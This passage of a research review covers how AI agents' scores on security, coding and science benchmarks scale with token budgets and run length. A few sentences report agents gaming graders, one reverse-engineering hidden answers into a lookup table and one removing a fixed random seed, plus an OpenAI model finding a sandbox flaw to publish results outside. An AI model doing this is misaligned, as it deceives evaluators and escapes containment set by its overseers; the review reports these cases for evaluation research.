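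On the capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, though McFadyen and colleagues set a low bar by counting a gain of 0.3 points over the last doubling as improvement. Newer models also had steeper curves, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between release date and slope. Ord had argued that a steeper curve would be more impressive than one that only shifts to the left. The models attempted the same tasks, so the mix of difficulty can't explain the difference in slope.

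The Last Ones is a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI built because capture-the-flag tasks test skills one at a time. It has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking data from a protected database, and AISI estimates that an expert would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the attack. With 100 million tokens per run, it completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview's progress was still rising at the token limit.

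AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer version's curve levelled off before 100 million tokens, at a high number of steps. The curve for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model they tested on this task, also levelled off, probably because the model could get no further. A flat curve can therefore mean either that a model has nearly finished the task or that it is stuck.

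AISI reports that no model completed The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens, so every model's completion rate would have been zero under a 10-million-token cap. The network was an easy target, though, because it had no active defenders or defensive software, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

A larger budget may help agents less in investigating an attack than in carrying one out. Kassianik and colleagues gave agents 31 questions about two past incidents to answer by searching security logs. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0 to 73.9 percent, and the strongest models came close to their best results within about 20 tool calls. However, the incidents are old and public, and some models could answer many of the questions without looking at the logs, so a larger budget could do little to improve those answers.

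### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can beat an older one by solving tasks the older one couldn't, by solving the same tasks more often, or by solving them with fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues call these reach, reliability and efficiency. A task is within a model's reach if at least two of its runs solve it. Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on tasks within reach, and efficiency is the number of output tokens that successful runs use on those tasks.

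The table converts their regression results into the estimated difference between the oldest and the newest model, for a task of average difficulty.

| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Output tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag tasks | +49 | +22 | −75% |
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | no clear change |
| TerminalBench | +25 | +15 | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | no clear change |
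| HealthBench | +10 | no clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | −19% |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that progress came mainly from reach and reliability. Efficiency improved on four of the six benchmarks. The improvement was large on the security tasks, where the newest model used about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest. Newer models also solve harder tasks, which can take more tokens and make the models look less efficient than they are. On the 27 security tasks that every model could solve, the newest used about 40 percent as many output tokens as the oldest, so the reduction doesn't come from a change in the mix of tasks.

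A task that newly counts as within reach may have been solvable before. If a model must solve a task at least twice in five runs for it to count, an older model that solves it 5 percent of the time has only a 2 percent chance of qualifying. That model could still have solved the task with enough restarts and a verifier, even though a newer model that solves it 60 percent of the time seems to have gained a new ability. AISI also found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the benchmark, which the averages hide.

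### One deep run or ten shallow ones

McFadyen and colleagues also used their runs to compare serial with parallel compute. They compared how often one run would succeed with the whole token budget and how often at least one of ten runs would succeed with a tenth of the budget each. The table gives averages across the six models at the largest budget tested.

| Benchmark | One run | Ten runs, a tenth of the budget each | Total budget at which ten runs overtake one (tokens) |
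|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

Splitting a token budget among ten agents helps only when a tenth of the budget is enough to make progress on the task. An agent without tools can answer an exam question in a few thousand tokens, but an agent that changes a software project first has to explore the code, and each of the ten agents would have to repeat that work.

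The two large gains are probably overstated. The comparison gives both sides the same token cap, but that does not mean they used the same number of tokens. Nearly all single runs on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam stopped early because the agent repeated itself, at least when it received no feedback, while ten fresh runs could go on using tokens. HealthBench's judge is also noisy. In a check against two stronger models, it scored 17 percent of answers too high by more than 0.2 on a scale of 0 to 1, and a similar share too low. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel, but they cancel only in an average, not when the best of ten answers is chosen. If the errors were independent, ten answers would have an 84 percent chance of including at least one with an inflated score. The problem is smaller than that because the errors tend to fall on the same questions.

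On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting the token budget into shorter runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, and so did Opus 4.6 on TerminalBench. Newer models gain less partly because a model that already succeeds 90 percent of the time can improve by at most ten percentage points. They also solve some tasks only late in a long run, so a run with a tenth of the budget ends before they reach a solution.

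Consistency matters as well. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, model tasks where each attempt gets a score and only the best one counts. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the expected best of *N* independent attempts is, for large *N*, about

*μ + σ√(2 ln N)*

The expected gain from repeating a task and keeping the best score is proportional to the standard deviation of the scores. With ten attempts, the expected best score is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. A model that averages 60 points with a standard deviation of 10 would therefore gain about 15 points, for a best score of about 75, while one that averages 80 with a standard deviation of 2 would gain only about 3, for a best score of 83. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored high on their tasks but varied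 little from run to run, so more runs added little.

They also found that splitting agents into small teams worked better than running them all separately or as one large team. On 12 long, automatically scored tasks, agents built on a small open model, Qwen3.8-27B, worked for 12 hours in teams of ten that shared notes. The best of ten such teams beat the best of 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, including one on exploiting a browser. It also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where they tried one. Giving each agent more time was a poor use of compute by comparison, with average scores on a machine-learning task rising from 52.0 points after 6 hours to 52.7 after 12.

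### Scoring and feedback that a reviewer lacks

A run in these experiments counts as a success if any of its answers is correct, even in the condition without feedback, where the agent doesn't know which answer was right. A real user gets either one final answer or several to sort through.

McFadyen and colleagues checked how much this matters by scoring only the first or the last answer of each run without feedback. Solve rates fell on most benchmarks, and fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. They did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that reached a correct answer kept it. This is reassuring for coding work, at least when the agent can run the program and see whether a change worked. The comparison between serial and parallel compute had the same result under all three scoring methods.

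Feedback made a large difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where allowing resubmission added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, resubmission added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. Feedback had no significant effect on success on the other three benchmarks, and the gain from a larger budget on FrontierMath was nearly the same with or without it. But the security agents always had feedback, which reviewers of ordinary software often lack, so these experiments don't show how steep the security curves would be without it.

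Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, used a stricter design and got much less encouraging results. They started a new run for every budget, and when an agent tried to finish early, they told it to keep working until its history reached a set length. Accuracy usually rose at first and then levelled off or fell, and in some cases it fell from the start. Individual tasks switched back and forth between solved and unsolved as the budget grew. With the open model Qwen3-235B on search tasks, the last statistically significant gain came at 112,000 tokens. Advice from a stronger model raised scores, but they still eventually levelled off or fell.

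The two studies overlap more than they appear to when these budgets are set beside 10 million tokens. Li and colleagues counted the length of the history, whereas AISI counts everything the model reads at every step. In the sixty-step run described earlier, a history of 130,000 tokens meant more than 4 million tokens read. Li and colleagues also used older models, mostly from 2025, and made agents continue after they thought they had finished, which gave the agents a chance to spoil a correct answer. A user who lets the agent stop when it is satisfied should get better results than Li and colleagues' agents did. Users should do worse than McFadyen and colleagues' curves if they can't tell which of several answers is right.

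Going from one run to four in parallel raised the chance that at least one was right by about half, but the agents often failed to pick the correct run, and GPT-5 was generally no better at picking it. A second agent that can search through the finished runs may help. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) tested such an agent on six benchmarks with three models, and the agent beat every other method of combining runs it was compared with.

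### One scaffold and a handful of runs

The main experiment used only one scaffold. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept it simple and regard their gains as a lower bound, since a scaffold designed for a particular benchmark could get more out of the same tokens. The scaffold, rather than the model, may also cause a plateau. In the March study, AISI could not say how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the scaffold, although newer models gained more than older ones with the same type of scaffold.

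Five runs per task are enough to show that success rises with budget, but not to locate the exact point where a curve flattens. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, calculate how many answers are needed to plot a precise curve when a system samples several answers and keeps the one that a verifier rates highest. A standard design with 100 questions needs 192,000 answers, or 1,920 per question, for 95 percent confidence that the curve is right to within about three points at 64 different budgets. FrontierMath is the weakest case here because it had only 12 problems, so the average gain of 11.7 points amounts to fewer than one and a half problems.

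Published scores can't replace controlled experiments, because most are reported without a token budget. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources and found that 42 gave no token limit. *CT0* (2026) reports the same problem with Cybench. It also notes that OpenAI reports capture-the-flag results as pass@12, which is not comparable with the result of a single attempt on a fixed budget.

Comparisons between models don't show what extra tokens do either. Only an experiment that changes the same model's budget can show that. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026), models averaged between 8.8 million and 58.1 million tokens per run on capture-the-flag challenges, and those that used more did not reliably do better. GPT-5.1 Codex Max had the best results and used fewer tokens than several weaker models. This is compatible with AISI's findings, because a weak model may use many tokens because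 it is not making progress.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

More compute can also make a model less accurate. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which accuracy falls as models reason for longer. In the simplest, the prompt mentions two objects, such as an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits there are, which is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 percent when it reasoned at length. With irrelevant Python code in the prompt, accuracy fell to about 80 percent. In the transcripts, models consider the simple answer and then return to the distracting details.

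The effect depended on the model and the task. When the researchers asked for more reasoning, OpenAI's o3 performed about the same on the probability version and better on the Python version. When predicting students' grades, Opus 4 responded to longer reasoning by giving less weight to hours of study and more to sleep and stress, which predict grades less well. A few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this. On standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned.

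DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 percent on its shortest answers to 30 percent on its longest when questions contained five distractors. This is the most dramatic figure, but it comes from a weaker design, in which the researchers let the model choose its own length, sampled five answers per question and ranked them by length. A model may write more when it is already confused, so the longer reasoning may not have caused the errors. The drop did not appear when the researchers set the length themselves.

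Follow-up work in 2026 found similar problems on other tests. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes accuracy that first rises with the length of reasoning and then falls as the output becomes repetitive. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tracks when models change their answers and reports that extra reasoning stops helping at about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes reasoning that only wastes tokens from reasoning that turns a right answer into a wrong one. The two need different remedies, because cutting wasted tokens does not prevent the model from abandoning a right answer.

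These experiments lengthened the reasoning before a single answer, while AISI's larger budgets mostly gave agents more turns, in which they can gather new facts. McFadyen and colleagues held reasoning at 16,000 tokens per call because accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks there, which fits the finding that longer reasoning eventually stops helping. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that extra compute works best when it produces varied attempts and something reliable can judge them. Code review resembles the fruit-counting task in that it includes irrelevant material, since most of the code in the window has nothing to do with the flaw. However, a reviewing agent that can run a test can use it to rule out a false lead, which Opus 4 could not do in the fruit-counting task.

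## Experiments with runs of a day or more

McFadyen and colleagues stopped their longest runs at 100 million tokens. Two benchmarks from mid-2026 let agents work for half a day, several days and, in one case, nearly three weeks. *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) followed agents for at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks. It comes from Seed, the AI research group of the Chinese technology company ByteDance.

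The main experiment used Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each model made three 12-hour runs on every task. These runs made up about 24,000 of the study's 38,000 hours.

### Twelve hours with a private grader

Of the 134 tasks, 39 concern science and machine learning and 36 concern software. The rest are optimisation problems, professional work, formal proofs and games. One software task is to rewrite the version-control program git in another programming language, and another is to build a tool that detects six kinds of security flaw in code. The tasks take human experts 57 hours on average and up to 320, according to the benchmark's records.

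The agent works in a sealed environment that contains the task materials and any tests it can run itself. It can submit its work to a second environment, which holds the hidden tests and returns a score, a verdict or a diagnosis. The agent can submit many times in a run, with waiting periods between submissions. The system also grades the agent's files at fixed intervals without showing the agent the results.

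Scores range from 0 to 100 and include credit for partial progress. The table shows the average of the best scores reached by each of four points in the run.

| Model | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours | Software tasks only, 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 49.8 | 51.3 | 67.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 46.3 | 48.4 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 39.3 | 54.1 |
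| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 37.4 | 50.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 31.0 | 43.0 |

All five models were still improving at 12 hours, but more and more slowly. Opus 4.8 gained 6.7 points when its time doubled from 2 to 4 hours, 4.1 from 4 to 8, and 3.2 from 6 to 12. AISI's security agents gained about the same amount with each doubling of the token budget, so the five models' curves flatten sooner. Hours and tokens are different measures, though, because hours include time spent waiting for tools and the model provider. GPT-5.4 had many service interruptions, especially after the sixth hour, which probably lowered its score.

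### A curve with three parameters

Zhu and colleagues found that the average score of each model closely follows what they call a log-sigmoid, a curve that is S-shaped when time is on a logarithmic axis:

*S(t) = S*max */ (1 + (t*mid */ t)^β)*

Here *S(t)* is the average best score after *t* hours, *S*max is the ceiling the curve approaches, and *t*mid is the time when the score reaches half of that ceiling. The exponent *β* sets how steep the curve is. Reaching nine tenths of the ceiling takes 81 times as long as reaching one tenth if *β* = 1, and nine times as long if *β* = 2.

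Opus 4.8 is a convenient example because round parameter values fit its scores well. With a ceiling of 55, a midpoint of 0.8 hours and *β* = 1, the formula is within half a point of all six published averages.

| Hours | Published score | Formula with round numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.0 | 39.3 |
| 4 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| 6 | 48.1 | 48.5 |
| 8 | 49.8 | 50.0 |
| 10 | 50.9 | 50.9 |
| 12 | 51.3 | 51.6 |

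On these numbers, Opus 4.8 gets halfway to its ceiling in 48 minutes. A 72-hour run would score 54.4, less than three points above a 12-hour run. The ceiling applies only to this model with this scaffold over roughly this length of time. Zhu and colleagues warn against reading it as a permanent limit, because a much longer run might let the model do parts of a task that it couldn't do in a shorter one.

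### Why solved parts might unlock others

They explain the curve by saying that each solved part of a task makes other parts easier. For example, an agent rewriting git can't check its version history until it can store files. Once storage works, several other commands become feasible.

In the model, a task consists of many small scoring units. Unit *i* is worth a share *μ*ᵢ of the attainable score, and *x* is the share that the agent has earned so far. A number *K*ᵢⱼ describes how much having solved unit *j* helps with unit *i*. The agent solves each remaining unit at random, at a rate proportional to the total help from the units it has already solved. The expected growth of the score is therefore

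*η Σ*ᵢ *Σ*ⱼ *μ*ᵢ*K*ᵢⱼ

where *i* runs over the unsolved units, *j* runs over the solved ones, and *η* is a constant that converts help into progress.

If help is spread evenly enough across the task, the double sum depends only on how much the agent has solved and how much remains, and is approximately *κx*(1 − *x*) for some constant *κ*. The score then grows at a rate of about *βx*(1 − *x*), where *β* = *ηκ*. Growth is slow at the beginning, when the agent has little to build on, and at the end, when little is left to gain. The product *x*(1 − *x*) is 0.09 at *x* = 0.1 and *x* = 0.9, compared with 0.25 at *x* = 0.5.

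So far the model measures progress against the difficulty the agent has reached, and the last step is to convert that into hours. Zhu and colleagues assume that each further level of difficulty multiplies the amount of searching by the same factor, and that the agent searches at a steady pace. If every level takes twice as much searching as the one before, the agent gets through roughly one more level each time the run doubles in length. Difficulty reached therefore grows with the logarithm of time, which gives

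*dx / d(ln t) = βx(1 − x)*

Integrating both sides gives ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)) = *β* ln(*t*/*t*mid). Solving for *x* and multiplying by the ceiling gives the log-sigmoid.

The approximation fails for a task with a bottleneck, where nothing else works until the agent gets one hard component right. The score on such a task stays flat for hours and then jumps. Averaging over many tasks smooths out the jumps, but it produces this curve only if the tasks have similar midpoints and speeds. If half the tasks are 90 percent solved and the other half are 10 percent solved, the average is 50 percent. The formula then predicts growth of 0.25*β*, but the true figure is 0.09*β*.

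EdgeBench's tasks don't look that uniform. Their individual curves include steady climbs, long plateaus and sudden breakthroughs. The paper offers the derivation as one mechanism sufficient to produce the curve, and lists these conditions as ways it could fail.

### How much the close fit proves

For all five models, the fitted curve accounts for at least 99.7 percent of the variation in the average score over time. It accounts for at least 99.3 percent in 28-hour runs on 80 tasks and 72-hour runs on 18 tasks.

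The log-sigmoid's close fit is less impressive than it sounds, because many formulas with three adjustable parameters can match a smooth line that rises and levels off. The scores form such a line because each is the best so far, so it can't fall, and averaging over 134 tasks removes the jumps. Zhu and colleagues tried three other formulas, which had typical errors of 0.398, 0.402 and 0.404 points, compared with 0.390 for the log-sigmoid. A log-linear line did clearly worse, at 0.717 points, although it has only two parameters. The data show that progress slows even on a logarithmic axis, but they don't establish which S-curve is right. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this and prefer the log-sigmoid because of the proposed mechanism.

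In a harder test, curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted scores for the rest of the 12 hours with a typical error of less than one point. But no model gained more than 4.5 points between hours 6 and 12, so large errors were unlikely.

The same curve can also arise with no learning at all. On the theory section's benchmark with evenly spread success rates, the average failure rate after *k* independent runs was 1/(*k* + 1), so the average success rate is

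*1 − 1/(k + 1) = 1 / (1 + 1/k)*

This is exactly a log-sigmoid with a ceiling of 1, a midpoint of one run and *β* = 1. Zhu and colleagues instead associate repeated sampling with the Weibull formula, and count its slightly worse fit as evidence that agents learn during a run. The Weibull formula describes independent attempts at one task, but not an average over tasks of different difficulty, so the shape of the curve can't show whether agents are learning or just getting lucky more often.

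Keeping only the best score also rewards luck when the scoring is noisy. While building the benchmark, the researchers saw an agent for the dungeon game NetHack remove the fixed random seed from its program, which made its results more variable. Over 311 submissions, its average score was 484 and its best was 1,501. On a fluid-dynamics task, an agent used the grader's error reports from more than 400 submissions to work out the hidden answers. It then submitted a lookup table that scored a perfect 1.000, while the best legitimate solution had scored 0.165. The researchers revised or dropped the affected tasks and limited submissions and feedback.

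The longer an agent runs, the more chances it has to find a shortcut. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes OpenAI on an internal model that keeps trying to reach a goal over a long time. OpenAI said this persistence could lead the model to exploit weaknesses in its environment. In one case, the model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox so that it could publish its results outside.

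### One 12-hour run against six restarts

To separate learning from luck, Zhu and colleagues tested Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks in two ways, each with 12 hours per task. In one, the agent worked continuously and kept its files, its results and the grader's feedback. In the other, it made six separate two-hour attempts, each from scratch, and only the best score counted. The continuous run averaged 43.0, and the best of the six attempts averaged 36.1.

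Both conditions give the agent many chances to make a good submission, so the extra 6.9 points must come from what it carried forward, which is direct evidence for the advantage of serial compute. In experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, ten short runs usually did better than one long run, but only one of the ten had to succeed. EdgeBench gives credit for partial progress on tasks that take experts days, so a two-hour attempt leaves much of the work undone.

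The size of the gap depends on when the restarts happen. Two six-hour attempts might have come closer to the continuous run's result. The experiment also tested only one model.

A GPT-5.5 run on another task better shows what an agent carries forward. The agent had to reproduce the published analysis of the first gravitational-wave detection from the detectors' raw data. Over 12 hours it made 224 submissions, and only 27 of them raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. It spent the first 11 getting a complete analysis to run and replacing one noisy estimate. Later it split a poor match with the published signal into smaller timing and alignment problems and searched for a solution to each.

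The grader's feedback then showed that the agent was losing most of its points on the speed and separation of the two black holes. The agent concentrated on that part and raised its score there from 64 to 89 in 17 submissions between hours 4 and 5. It then left that part alone and repaired the signal from one of the two detectors, raising that score from about 47 to 95. The total score rose from 42.8 to 67.0. A fresh agent would have had to rebuild the analysis before it could learn where it was losing points. The final result was still weak on three of the five graded components, with scores between 43 and 57.

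The six restarts discarded both the files and the conversation, but a further test kept the files. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 worked on 14 tasks in a Ralph loop, which repeatedly starts the agent with an empty context window in the same workspace. Each time, the agent reads a progress file, works for up to two hours and updates the file. The system also adds the grader's feedback to the file.

| Setting, 12 hours in total | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 |
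|---|---|---|
| One continuing session | 42.6 | 26.1 |
| One session with an explicit goal to keep pursuing | 43.1 | 31.8 |
| Fresh windows with shared files and notes | 43.4 | 27.6 |

Emptying the window every couple of hours did no harm on average, as long as the agent kept its files and notes. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so this only suggests that Opus 4.8's advantage in the restart experiment came mostly from saved work and written records rather than from the conversation itself. Scores on some tasks also changed a lot. With fresh windows, GPT-5.5's score fell from 72.4 to 52.6 on building a compiler and rose from 38.5 to 62.2 on tracing the source of groundwater pollution. Each figure is an average of at most three runs, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

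### A million tokens against 200,000

Zhu and colleagues tested whether a larger context window still helps when an agent can use files and notes. They ran Opus 4.8 on 42 tasks with context windows of 200,000 and one million tokens, allowing files, notes and compaction in both conditions. With the larger window, the agent scored 5.8 points higher after 2 hours and 4.4 points higher after 12, and it was ahead at every checkpoint in between.

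A gap of 4.4 points late in a run can take hours to close. Across all 134 tasks, Opus 4.8 with the larger window took about five hours to come within 4.4 points of its 12-hour score. If the 42 tasks behave similarly, an agent with the smaller window needs 12 hours to reach the score that an agent with the larger window reaches in about five.

The larger window's advantage was greatest at the two-hour mark. It should have grown as the run got longer if the window helped mainly by letting the agent remember work from many hours earlier. The larger window may instead help because the agent can keep more code, test output and feedback in context while it works on a problem, and because compaction interrupts it less often. This would also help reconcile the result with the Ralph loop, where the agent wrote its notes knowing that the next session would depend on them, whereas compaction can come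 in the middle of a problem.

The comparison controls for time but not computation, so some of the gain may come from the extra compute that a longer history requires. Because both agents chose for themselves what to read, the experiment didn't test whether a model finds more flaws when someone loads a whole codebase into its context window.

The ranking of models might also have been different if all of them had used the same size of context window. In the main experiment, Opus 4.8 ran primarily with the million-token window, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 with 256,000 tokens, and the two Chinese models with 200,000. Opus 4.8 finished 2.9 points ahead of GPT-5.5, which is less than the 4.4 points that the larger window added on the 42 tasks.

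### How fast newer models improve during a run

Zhu and colleagues also compared how much models released from September 2025 onwards improved in two hours. A model that already knows a lot about a task can score well without learning anything, so they selected 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts scored similarly, at around 7 points out of 100. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, gained about eight times as much over the next two hours as GPT-5-Codex, released 221 days earlier. A line through the two leading models at each date gives a doubling time of roughly three months for this gain.

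Submission rates rose only for the GPT models, but later models turned a larger share of their submissions into new best scores. This fits McFadyen and colleagues' finding that newer models have steeper curves on security tasks.

Still, the evidence doesn't quite support calling this "learning speed". Two models can make equally poor first attempts but differ in how much they know that becomes useful once the basic program runs. The GPT models worked in Codex and the others in Claude Code, so improvements in the scaffolds may have contributed too. The measure also can't keep doubling for long, because a model that starts at 7 points can gain at most 93.

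People may still use long stretches of time better than AI agents do. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2026 coding-contest study by Mang and colleagues in which agents levelled off while strong human contestants kept improving. Ord saw a similar pattern earlier in METR's older chart of machine-learning research tasks.

### Rebuilding programs without their source

MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, involves larger projects and more closely resembles investigating unfamiliar software. According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, the agent has to rebuild an entire program without access to its source code or the internet. It can run the original on any input and see the output, read the documentation, and look at sample tests. It must use these to work out what the program does and design a new one that behaves identically.

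The new program passes only if its output exactly matches the original's on every one of hundreds or thousands of tests. The agent can run some of these tests at any time. Epoch AI explains that about a third stay hidden because an agent that could see them all could write a lookup table instead of a program. The scaffold is simple and uses compaction.

MirrorCode is designed for long runs. Many software benchmarks stop an agent after it has spent $1 to $10, and their runs last minutes or at most hours, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In MirrorCode's best-known result, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a toolkit for analysing evolutionary trees with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. The run took 14 hours and cost $251, so a $10 limit would have stopped it at 4 percent of that cost.

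Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks for gotree. At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours, which makes the agent about 6 to 49 times as fast. The range is wide because the human time was judged rather than measured. Even at the low estimate, the agent cost only about $3 for each hour of human work.

The agent's best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and missed one unusual case in a rarely used command. Epoch AI regards them as near-perfect, but the agent still failed because the benchmark counts a program as solved only if it passes every test. That is a severe standard for a large program. If tests were independent, a program that handled 99.9 percent of cases correctly would have only a 14 percent chance of passing all 2,001.

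At least one run achieved a perfect score on 17 of the 25 target programs, and on four more the best run passed over 99 percent of the tests, according to the paper's results as Clark quotes them. The agents struggled most with ruff, a tool that checks and formats Python code. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* gives solve rates of 56 percent for Opus 4.7, 44 percent for GPT-5.5 and 32 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Programs that fell short usually passed at least 90 percent of their tests. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30 percent.

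Accounts differ on the largest programs. The Decoder reports that no model solved any of the tasks in the largest of three size groups. According to the passage Clark quotes, Opus 4.7 successfully rebuilt pkl, a configuration language with 61,000 lines of code. Both accounts can be true if pkl belongs to the middle group, or if "successfully" has the looser meaning that Epoch AI gives it for gotree.

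The longest run Epoch AI mentions was on one of these very large tasks. The agent worked for 19 days without human help and spent $2,600, or about $6 an hour. If The Decoder is right about that group of tasks, the agent did not solve this one. The run shows that a 2026 agent can keep working on one project for weeks, but not whether the last two weeks brought it any closer to a working program.

Longer runs do not always cost more, and newer models can cost more or less than their predecessors. The Decoder reports that, on the same tasks, GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5, while Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Opus 4.1.

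The paper allowed 1 billion tokens per attempt on small and medium programs, with no time limit. Epoch AI has since raised the budget to 10 billion tokens on its public leaderboard, which is 100 times the largest budget McFadyen and colleagues used, but it stops every attempt after seven days. That limit would have stopped the 19-day run less than 40 percent of the way through. The leaderboard also drops the small programs and uses two programming languages per target, generally Go and the less common Ada. Epoch AI cautions that its scores are not comparable with the paper's. Comparing them can't isolate the effect of the larger budget, because removing the easy programs lowers a model's score while more tokens may raise it.

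The most serious doubt about MirrorCode is contamination, because all of the target programs are open source and the models have probably seen the original code in training. Without internet access, agents can't look the code up, but they may still remember it. The researchers screened for memorised code and found that agents had rebuilt several programs with no sign of memorisation and failed on others that showed signs of it. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation does not dominate the results but may contribute to them.

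Clark reads the results as evidence that agents can orient themselves in an unfamiliar program and reproduce it just by observing how it responds. Partial memory of the program's structure would weaken that evidence, because the agent could use its experiments to fill in details instead of discovering the design. The successes on programs that passed the screen support Clark's reading, though a model can know how such tools usually work without having memorised any particular one.

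## Experiments that vary how much code the model is shown

A security reviewer usually has all the source code and must decide how much of it to give the model at once. Neither MirrorCode nor EdgeBench tests this choice, because MirrorCode's agents had no source code to read and EdgeBench, which compared window sizes, let its agents choose what to read.

### Flaws that lie between functions

In the earlier example of a flaw split between files, one function copied data without checking its length. Suppose this routine copies *n* bytes into a buffer with room for 64, and four functions call it. Three of them reject anything longer than 64 bytes before calling, and the fourth passes on whatever length arrives from the network. If the fourth function also checked, the program would be safe, even though the copy routine would be unchanged. A reviewer who sees only the routine can't tell these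 two programs apart, so giving the same verdict on both would be wrong for one of them.

A reviewer also needs less code to show that the routine is unsafe than to show that it is safe. The routine, the one careless caller and the path that an outsider's data takes to reach it are enough to show that it is unsafe. To show that it is safe, the reviewer needs every caller, because the fourth may be careless even if the other three are careful.

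*Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (Lira, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) describes a real flaw of this kind in libgit2, a library that implements the version-control program git. When a parsing function receives an empty packet, it reports success but returns a null pointer, one that points to nothing, which could be a deliberate signal. A function in another file relies on the reported success and uses the pointer without checking it. Neither function is clearly wrong when read alone.

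Seven of the ten most dangerous software weaknesses of 2024 often span more than one function, according to *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization* (Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli, 2025). These seven include writing outside a buffer, using memory after releasing it and leaving out a permission check.

A current model can find security flaws much more often when it also sees the surrounding code. For *VulContextBench*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 111 changes to open-source projects that each introduced a known security flaw, and marked the code a reader needs in order to recognize the flaw. GPT-5.5 identified the flaw in 27.0 percent of samples when it saw only the change, and in 75.1 percent when it also saw the marked code.

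That code came to only about 120 lines per flaw, or roughly 1,000 tokens, usually in two or three files. But people and models who already knew the answer had selected it, and their selection gives the reader a hint. The 75 percent therefore shows what a nearly perfect search could achieve. A reviewer who adds more code still has to find those 120 lines among everything else.

### From lines to tokens

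In Heelan's experiment with o3, 12,000 lines of Linux kernel code came to about 100,000 tokens, or about 8.3 tokens per line. *Code-Augur* (2026), which describes a team of flaw-finding agents, gives the size of a much larger program, the network analyser Wireshark. The table applies Heelan's rate to Wireshark and to a full context window.

| Code | Lines | Tokens | Share of a 1-million-token window |
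|---|---|---|---|
| One command in the kernel's file-sharing server, with the code it relies on | 3,300 | 27,000 | 3% |
| All commands in that server | 12,000 | 100,000 | 10% |
| The most that fits | 120,000 | 1 million | 100% |
| Wireshark | 2.1 million | 17.5 million | 17.5 windows |

Instructions and reasoning also take up space in the context window, and the number of tokens per line varies with the programming language and how densely people write code. The earlier round figure of 100,000 lines is therefore a safer estimate.

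### Why extra code can hide a flaw

Context rot can make a model miss the faulty line, but a larger program would be harder to review even with perfect recall, because sound code can also look suspicious. Suppose a model reports only the most suspicious function it sees, and the flawed function looks worse than 99 percent of sound ones. The probability that the flawed function ranks first is 0.99^100, or 37 percent, with 100 sound functions in the prompt, and 2 percent with 400.

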